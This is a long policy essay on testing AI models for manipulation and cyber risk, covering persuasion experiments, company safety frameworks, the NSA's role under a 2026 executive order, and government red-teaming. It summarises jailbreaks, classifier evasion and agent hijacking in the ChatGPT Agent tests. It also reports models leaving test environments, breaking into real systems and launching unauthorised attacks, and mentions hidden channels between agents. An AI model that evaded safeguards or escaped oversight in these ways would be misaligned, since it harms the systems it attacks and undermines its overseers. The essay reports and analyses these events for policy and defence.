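*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes an experiment at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. They presented it in May 2025, according to UC San Diego. Hospital staff randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email in each of eight months in 2023, using ten different emails in all. Employees who clicked saw only an error page if they were in the untrained group. Those who clicked in the other four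 groups saw one of four kinds of lesson on how to spot phishing.

On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The wording of the email made a difference about 17 times as large. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once. Employees who had recently finished the hospital's compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

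More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later. They may have been more careful to begin with, but employees who finished a plain page of advice showed no such reduction, which is some evidence against that explanation.

Without the untrained group for comparison, managers at the hospital might have credited the lessons for a drop in clicks that came from the choice of emails. If the hospital had sent everyone the vacation email first and the password email last, clicks would have fallen by 29 points. A click is only the first step of a real attack, and the study covered one employer, so the 1.7 points may not hold elsewhere. But Ho and colleagues cite an earlier trial with 14,000 employees of another organisation that found no benefit from such training.

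Testers of chatbots should copy the untrained group and the variety of emails. Their job will be harder, though, because people can dispute whether a chatbot deceived someone and whether it changed that person's mind.

### Champions against chatbots

Researchers who study persuasion usually ask people what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind on British policy proposals. People rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

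| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| AI models | about 12.9 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI model gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

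The AI models seem to have won by writing more, and faster. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

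None of this shows that the models manipulated anyone. The researchers had told them to persuade people by giving information, which is rational persuasion if the information is true. But some of it was false, and false claims were associated with changes of mind about as strongly as true ones. A chatbot that persuades someone with invented statistics has deceived them, but their attitude score changes just as it would if the statistics were real.

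People also couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied. Bug bounties and coordinated disclosure depend on somebody noticing a flaw, so reports from users will probably miss a lot of manipulation. The automated fact-checking that Hackenburg and colleagues used doesn't depend on the victim noticing, though it can miss a misleading selection of true facts.

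When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. They found no lasting effect on donations. A severity score for manipulation would need to include both how long the effect lasts and what people do in the meantime, because a false belief that lasts a week can still determine how someone votes or whether they transfer money.

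### Eight weeks of covert argument

The conversations with debaters and AI models lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers paid the participants. Few people would choose to spend that long arguing with a chatbot about policy. A company that wanted to influence its users might instead secretly change the chatbot's instructions.

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Security teams know how to deal with such a change, because it breaks a rule about who may alter the system and the company can reverse it. If xAI's managers had approved the same instructions, users would have read the same words, but a security team would have had no breach to report.

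Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a subtler form of persuasion. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

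The covert campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for the open conversation. The 1-point estimate could easily be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert campaign's effect was 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation's was 0.36.

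The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to make basic income come up more often, but the chatbot still raised it in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, twice the average for the whole group but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

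Rarity explains only part of the tenfold gap. The covert argument was also much weaker. Conversations where it came up contained a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People also answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, which favoured it.

This experiment comes closer to manipulation than the contest with debaters, because the chatbot hid its purpose. But the chatbot's arguments may have been sound, and Velez and colleagues didn't measure whether those arguments deceived people or played on their fears. The results are evidence about concealment, but they show little about what flattery or false urgency would do.

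The results also don't set an upper limit on how persuasive a company could make a chatbot, because the researchers kept their chatbot's instructions restrained and a developer could train a model specifically to persuade. On the other hand, the researchers chose a subject on which opinions should be easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. Even with the restrained instructions, users were more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

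A small effect could still matter if it reached enough people. If 10 million voters used the same chatbot, a shift of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 votes, although this experiment can't rule out no shift at all. Velez and colleagues want future tests to measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how well it works. Security teams already weigh exposure when they decide what to patch first.

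Outsiders could also check for covert persuasion by sending a chatbot the same questions at regular intervals and looking for changes in its answers. Security teams similarly monitor important files for unauthorised changes. Auditors could raise an alarm without first settling whether anyone had been harmed. But they would have to pose as many kinds of user, because a chatbot that argues against each person's own views may give a neutral answer to an auditor who hasn't stated any.

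### Counting manipulative tactics

Testers studying manipulation itself have to look at both how a model argues and whether people change their minds. Akbulut and colleagues did both with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants read cards with one-sided information about a policy, an investment or a food supplement. The others talked to the model, which had a hidden goal, such as steering them towards a risky fund. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in the other gave it the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up.

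A second AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when the researchers had told the tested model to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when they hadn't. Yet on many measures, the tested model changed people's beliefs and actions about as often without the instruction as with it. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change, while vilifying other groups was correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when it was already failing to persuade someone.

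A developer can't use the number of manipulative sentences as a measure of harm, because training a model to avoid clumsy appeals to guilt would lower the count but might make the model more persuasive. The count is still worth having because, under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, an attempt to manipulate someone is wrong even if it fails. Employers take the same view of an employee who tries and fails to open restricted payroll files.

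The outcomes are harder to interpret. Talking to a model may be more engaging than reading cards, so the difference between those two groups doesn't measure manipulation. In the fairer comparison, between the two versions of the model, the instruction to manipulate made a clear difference on only a few measures, including how often people switched their preference from one supplement to another.

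The model had the most effect on investment decisions and the least on health, and people in India responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. A developer that tested a model only on American voters would learn little about its effect on Indian investors. As in the trials of misuse, the researchers had to use harmless substitutes, such as invented funds and small bonuses, and they told participants the truth afterwards.

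### What companies and the EU do about it

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of severe risks in September 2025 and told reporters that it was running tests with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A model reaches the manipulation threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and severe harm could reasonably follow. The company would then have to argue, in a document called a safety case, that its safeguards made the model acceptable to release.

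When the company revised the framework in April 2026, it added lower warning levels for some other risks, including biological and chemical weapons, but not for manipulation. It still calls the manipulation threshold "exploratory". The company doesn't say how large a change must be to count as substantial, so outsiders can't tell whether the 12.9-point shift in the contest with debaters would qualify. A review of the revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework more generally for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

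Google DeepMind argues against very costly protection from theft for such a model, partly because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. The hospital experiment casts doubt on society's ability to do so, since employees trained to spot deception did barely better than untrained ones. Society has other defences, such as outside audits and a free press, but nobody has tested how well they would work against a persuasive chatbot.

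By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks. An earlier version had included it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and models acting autonomously. OpenAI now tracks only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be measurable, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit these criteria and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of influence campaigns. Fortune (2025) reported that experts disagreed about the new framework overall.

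The decision follows from OpenAI's criteria. Nobody has shown that a persuasive chatbot could kill thousands of people, and the effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months. But the criteria suit disasters, so a company that relies on them may never track a harm that affects millions of people slightly. OpenAI's remaining rules also depend on OpenAI to enforce them, so they offer little protection against a company that quietly instructs its own chatbot to influence people, the danger Velez and colleagues set out to test.

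In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, lists four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons such as biological ones. So OpenAI has a reason to assess manipulation even though its own framework doesn't track it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU's AI Act, as The Next Web reported. In the United States, the test for a covered frontier model concerns only cyber capability.

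Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques or exploit their vulnerabilities, but only where the systems cause significant harm or are likely to. The ban might well apply if the bank's chatbot tricked its customer out of her savings. It is much less likely to apply to a chatbot that moved a million people's opinions slightly, because no single person would have suffered much. Regulators would also have to show that the chatbot's technique had changed the customer's decision, a problem testers also have.

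Legislators could avoid some of this difficulty by forbidding something that testers can check. For example, a law could require companies to disclose any instruction to a chatbot to change its users' opinions. A hidden instruction would be a violation even if it had changed nobody's mind. Auditors could look for it in the company's records and in the chatbot's answers, and the company could remove it. The law wouldn't help with a model that had learned during training to flatter or frighten people, because there would be no instruction to find.

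## Whether security agencies should test AI models

Testing a model before release depends on someone outside the company having access to it. In Britain, a civilian institute does this testing. In June 2026, the United States gave much of this work to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose staff know more than almost anyone about how hackers work. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, keeps most of its work secret, and has no particular skill in judging medical advice or hiring decisions.

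### Thirty days with a new model

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests that measure a model's cyber capability. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as covered frontier models. The Commerce Department, which houses the civilian testing centre CAISI, is only consulted.

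The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and together they can choose "trusted partners", such as banks or power companies, to get the model early.

The 30 days come before release to those partners, not release to the public. If a developer finished a model on 1 March, government testers might have it until the end of the month, and the partners might then use it through April to find and patch flaws in their own systems. The public might get it in May. The order does not limit how long the partners' stage can last.

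As in coordinated disclosure, defenders get a head start on attackers. The benefit depends on how fast the partners can patch. Many organisations still hadn't finished patching Log4Shell after seven months, so a few weeks' head start may help a large bank much more than a small hospital.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if big developers stayed out, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that the order relies on existing budgets, and that hackers would have good reason to target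 the sensitive model details the government collected.

### How voluntary the framework is

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. These events are the main evidence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, a think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party. Conner accepts that no single step creates a licence, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will probably treat a government request as an order.

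The framework did little to settle the matter. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was finished and that companies would come in the next day to discuss it, but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner (2026) repeated the charge of de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*, on the legal site Lawfare. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered or whether a company that joined could still share its models with other governments. The second question matters a good deal to Britain's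 testers.

Conner's two articles give one person's view, but people on the right have made the same complaint. In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, called the order a "de facto involuntary" approval system. The essay's author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

Just Security, a legal forum, argued that courts would quickly have stopped a mandatory scheme unless an existing law or a new one from Congress authorised it. Courts are a weaker check on requests than on formal licences, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge.

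The charge fits June 2026 well, but it is harder to say whether it fits the following months. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released newer models to the public by December, so the government wasn't blocking every release, but outsiders can't tell whether it had asked for delays or changes first. Conner acknowledges that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. His stronger argument is about the lack of published rules. Without them, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's, or let only one political party use a new model before an election, and outsiders wouldn't know why.

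The government could publish a lot without giving away its tests. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would keep the benchmark classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review. An attacker would learn very little from this screen.

### What the NSA knows that others don't

The best reason to involve security agencies is that a model's danger depends on what attackers can already do, which the agencies may know better than civilian testers. If a model found a way into widely used hospital software, a civilian tester would record a serious new ability. The NSA might know that a foreign intelligence service had already used the same weakness for a year, so the model would add little for that service but a lot for a criminal gang. People who test models for misuse need to know what attackers can already do, and they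 usually have to guess.

Security agencies also have staff with security clearances and secure buildings, so they can keep test questions secret. They can base a test on a real attack that the victim never made public. They can also help companies protect their models. In a memorandum of 5 June, the president told the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

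Security agencies also have working relationships abroad. In May 2026, CISA, the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand jointly published advice on using AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). A new AI regulator would need years to build ties like these.

All of this supports giving security agencies a part in testing, but it doesn't show that the NSA should have the last word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Mistakes are fairly likely, and METR spotted the impossible tasks in ExploitGym only because it could examine them.

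When the NSA judged commercial products under the Orange Book, the criteria were public, so makers could argue with the evaluators. AI developers may not know where the NSA has set its new threshold, which would make it harder for them to argue that it is in the wrong place.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, check the assessments. These centres work mainly for the government and take no money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, which would make favouritism easier to spot.

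This is a cheap improvement, since the centres already have cleared staff and secure buildings. However, they depend on contracts from the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, so they would be independent of the companies but not of the agency they were checking.

### A threshold for one kind of danger

The threshold for a covered frontier model is based only on cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking would fall below it even if it gave expert help with nerve agents or was unusually good at persuading people to hand over their savings. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift toward AI security and away from AI safety, which was the concern of President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked.

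The gap may be smaller than it looks. The most capable general models tend to be good at many things, so a cyber threshold will probably catch most of those that are good at chemistry. But it won't catch a specialised model that works only on biological data.

A capability test also measures only what a model can do when asked. It does not cover what the model does unasked, such as GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in UK AISI's simulations. Two models with the same score on the classified benchmark could differ greatly in what they do unasked. Several companies' models left their test environments and broke into real systems in the summer of 2026, so this behaviour seems at least as important as the score.

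CAISI could in theory test for everything the NSA leaves out. But it has a small budget and no permanent director, so it cannot also take on manipulation, medical advice and the behaviour of agents.

### Deciding whether to reveal a flaw

When the NSA finds a software flaw that nobody else knows about, it can tell the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the product, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to spy. With a model that finds flaws quickly, the agency faces this choice more often. Government testers who spend 30 days with such a model may finish with a long list of weaknesses in other companies' software. Executive Order 14409 allows for limits on how the government uses a model during that time, but any limits would be in the framework, which is unpublished.

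The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in a charter in November 2017. An agency that finds a flaw that isn't publicly known submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one working day, and those with a stake in the flaw then have five working days to agree or object. If they can't settle a disagreement, a board from ten departments and agencies decides, by a vote if necessary. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security.

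The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or police work against how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how much damage they could do with it. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the product's maker within seven working days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must review the case again every year.

The charter followed a public failure. The NSA had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret and built an exploit for it, which outsiders obtained and published in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, malicious software called WannaCry used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts.

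Nobody outside the government can tell how well the process works now. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in 2025 that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, according to its first public count. The government did not include the number it had withheld, so 39 could be nearly all of the flaws or a small share.

AI adds two complications. The charter allows exceptions where an agreement with a private partner restricts what the government can share, and a developer's confidentiality terms might count as one. The charter also excludes the misuse of a product's ordinary features. A jailbreak uses only the text box, so it may fall outside the process, and an agency that found a good one might be free to keep it secret without asking anyone. The government could fix both problems by publicly promising that testers will report every flaw they find, whether in the model or by using it, to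 the company that can fix it. No such promise exists, perhaps because the NSA would lose some opportunities for spying.

### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the White House (2026) launched in July under the name Gold Eagle. It is supposed to check incoming reports, get the most important patches out first, and coordinate the search for flaws so that people don't scan the same code twice. The Treasury leads it, with the NSA and CISA. The White House promised "a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no figures.

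Reports arrive through VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's online system. Software sorts them, and the center's analysts take on those that need coordination. Katie Moussouris, who has long worked on vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that the center lacked funding for enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. FLARE-AI can send reports of AI flaws to the same system, so they may have to compete with a large number of ordinary reports.

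Moussouris also worried about collecting so many unpatched flaws in one place, since a hostile government could break into a single database instead of a thousand companies. She doubted that the Treasury should lead the programme, because researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with the CERT Coordination Center and CISA. The Treasury got the job partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the programme. He wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which Congress had already tasked with warning people about vulnerabilities.

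The critics did see some use in it. Government analysts know which industries criminals and foreign states are targeting, so they can tell a water company which of fifty patches to install first. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thought this was an important role for the government, although he expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the maker before anyone else. Speed matters, since the security company Mandiant found in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits.

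Moussouris asked the Treasury to record a baseline at the start so that people could later tell whether Gold Eagle had helped. That is good advice for any new institution in this field, including those proposed for AI flaws.

### CISA on the sidelines

CISA would be the obvious security agency to work on AI because it doesn't spy and has handled vulnerability disclosure for years. But *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that around 1,000 of its workers have left since Trump returned to office. Sources in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (May 2026) said that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos, and that companies no longer knew whom to share their intelligence with.

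On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society and critical infrastructure operators (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). Nextgov/FCW reported that the task force had 120 days to analyse AI's risks and opportunities. CISA had no visible part in it. A month later, experts still feared that the task force would struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

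*Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Clayton also became acting national cyber director in late November. A senior official said the appointment would last only until the Senate confirmed a permanent director. In the meantime, one intelligence official was responsible for the spy agencies, the AI task force and the White House's cyber policy. That may speed up decisions, but it leaves fewer people who can object when intelligence gathering and public safety conflict.

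The nominee to lead CISA, Mike LoSapio, faced opposition from both parties. The agency was hiring again, with about 400 candidates in the process and plans for at least 600 more. If all of them join, CISA will have replaced about as many people as it lost, but not their experience or contacts.

Every American body that might test AI is short of staff. This counts against any plan that adds duties without adding people, but it doesn't favour a civilian tester over a security agency.

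### Advice on how to test safely

The most useful product of the American arrangement so far is probably the set of voluntary guidelines that CISA, the NSA and CAISSI published in October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models under test. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the government's most detailed advice on securing test environments.

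Much of the advice is ordinary security practice. Companies should put controls at every layer, from the model and the software that runs it to the computer and the network, so that a mistake at one layer doesn't give a model access to the whole internet. They should use monitoring tools from outside the test environment, and search the environment for notes or hidden channels that agents could use to work together secretly. Executives should personally decide whether to restart a paused project once they know the risks.

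Other parts are specific to AI. The agencies warned companies not to rely only on AI systems to watch the models they are testing. They also advised companies to have both people and AI systems try to get past a control before using it. Companies should use AI for this only where an unintended action by the AI couldn't damage critical systems.

This advice conflicts with current practice. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because their tests produce more data than people can read. To follow the guidelines, a company would have to hire many more reviewers, run fewer tests, or choose carefully which records people should read, and the agencies can't require it to do any of these.

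They also encouraged companies to use independent auditors. Critics had complained that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on a few small research organisations, such as METR, instead of established security firms. An audit of a test environment probably needs both, because the security firms know more about networks and the research organisations know more about how models behave.

Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to a White House deadline to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the month. The agreement follows the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors start, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors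 should check.

### Britain and the European Union

UK AISI is part of a civilian department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It gets help from the intelligence community through the NCSC, but it runs the tests itself and publishes many of the results, including unflattering ones such as its study of cheating.

The British government set up the institute to test AI models, not regulate them, so it depends on companies for access. The European Commission has more power. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the AI Act, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported.

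| | United States, under the order | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | The NSA's director | A civilian institute | The European Commission |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons, crime, models that act on their own | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
| Access to models | Voluntary, on paper | Voluntary | The Commission can require it |
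| What the public can read | The order, but not the framework or the benchmark | Many test results | The law and the code of practice |

The European system may not cover models that are still being tested, the stage at which American agencies have been most active. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December over the summer's break-ins. But the models were being tested at the time, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research.

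Britain's division of labour looks like the best of the three for testing. Security agencies contribute their knowledge of attackers, and a civilian body decides what to test and publish. This arrangement would be better still with some of the Commission's power to insist on access. The American government had the beginnings of something similar, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST their major models before release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. The NSA is therefore not the only source of secrecy in American testing.

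### Investigating what went wrong

Testing can't prevent every accident, so someone also needs to investigate the ones that happen. Independent investigators do this for plane crashes and publish their findings. The Cyber Safety Review Board, whose account of Log4Shell is still the fullest, was the nearest equivalent in cybersecurity. Its members came from the government and from companies such as Google and CrowdStrike, according to SecurityWeek.

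After Chinese hackers read the email of senior American officials in 2023, the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul, and the company made large changes. But the Board couldn't compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for competitors of the companies it examined.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all members of its advisory boards, including the Cyber Safety Review Board and a board on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The Cyber Safety Review Board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese government that had broken into several American phone companies. So when AI models began to break into real companies in 2026, the United States had no standing body to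 investigate. The companies mostly investigated themselves, with help from organisations they had chosen.

In September, Senator Ed Markey proposed a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at AI companies (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, during a series of technology outages, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents, along with safeguards for the government's own AI agents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

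An investigator needs evidence, and an AI company may delete the records of a test long before anyone asks for them. A House bill from July would require developers to preserve forensic records, report incidents and build a way to shut their models down, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). A rule like that would make a new board much more useful, and the power to demand documents, which the old board lacked, would make it more useful still.

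Congress hasn't agreed that it needs new laws. At a hearing on 2 December, Democrats called for new rules on AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Some members suggested that existing law might be enough to deal with AI-driven attacks (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*).

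Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three larger proposals in December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. They differ in how much they would require of developers before a release, but all three would let the government block dangerous models and would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department rather than a security agency.

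## What joint work between AI companies and security teams has shown

AI companies and security teams have worked together to test safeguards, search widely used software for flaws and investigate tests that went wrong, even though Congress hasn't decided how they should cooperate. Most detailed accounts of this work come from the participants, usually the AI company, which can choose what to describe. So the accounts are better evidence of what joint work can achieve than of how often it succeeds. Outsiders can check some claims, such as how many flaws received CVE numbers.

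### Government testers with inside access

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with UK AISI and the American testing centre then called CAISI. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless to attackers because of other protections. The team then combined them with a method of hijacking the AI agent, and this attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

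This is probably the best published example of Sinha and colleagues' point that attackers go through whichever layer is weakest. A team that knew only ordinary software might have dismissed the two vulnerabilities, and one that tested only the model wouldn't have looked for them.

UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer because it concerned safeguards against biological misuse, where weaknesses have no simple patch. From May 2025 its testers looked for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gave them access no attacker would have, including to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI responded by changing the product,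 changing how it enforced its rules, or retraining its filters.

OpenAI reported that UK AISI considered the safeguards much stronger by the end. Testers then needed sophisticated techniques to get past them, and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker. This is a prediction, because bans were off during the tests. An attacker who spread the work over many accounts might have avoided a ban for longer.

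Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar tests of its constitutional classifiers. The government testers got models with no protection, full protection and levels in between, and could see how the classifiers scored each message. They found ways to mislead the classifiers and disguise harmful text. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually, but it redesigned its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak, because patching that jailbreak alone would not have stopped similar attacks. This went further than OpenAI's response to the 2023 leak of training data, which blocked one exploit but left the memorised text in the model.

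Both companies concluded that repeated testing with deep access is more useful than a single test before release. That is plausible, but neither compared the two approaches on the same system. Neither said how many attacks still worked when it published its findings. The government testers could have filled these gaps, but UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* leaves the details to the companies, and NIST referred readers to the companies' blog posts. UK AISI has since published unflattering results about several companies' models, so testers who depend on voluntary access can evidently disclose more than UK AISI and NIST did here.

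### A filter for nuclear questions

Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. A private company can't easily judge whether an answer about nuclear physics would help someone build a bomb, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment, then wrote a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with Anthropic. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones.

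Because the NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts to test the filter. The NNSA checked the results. Anthropic reported that the filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

Those three figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. But in real conversations, most people who ask about nuclear physics are students or have been reading the news. The test had so few harmless prompts that finding no false alarms can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations.

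The filter raised some false alarms once it was running. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing those events. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The filter also caught Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Anthropic says the filter works well on real conversations but gives no error rates for them.

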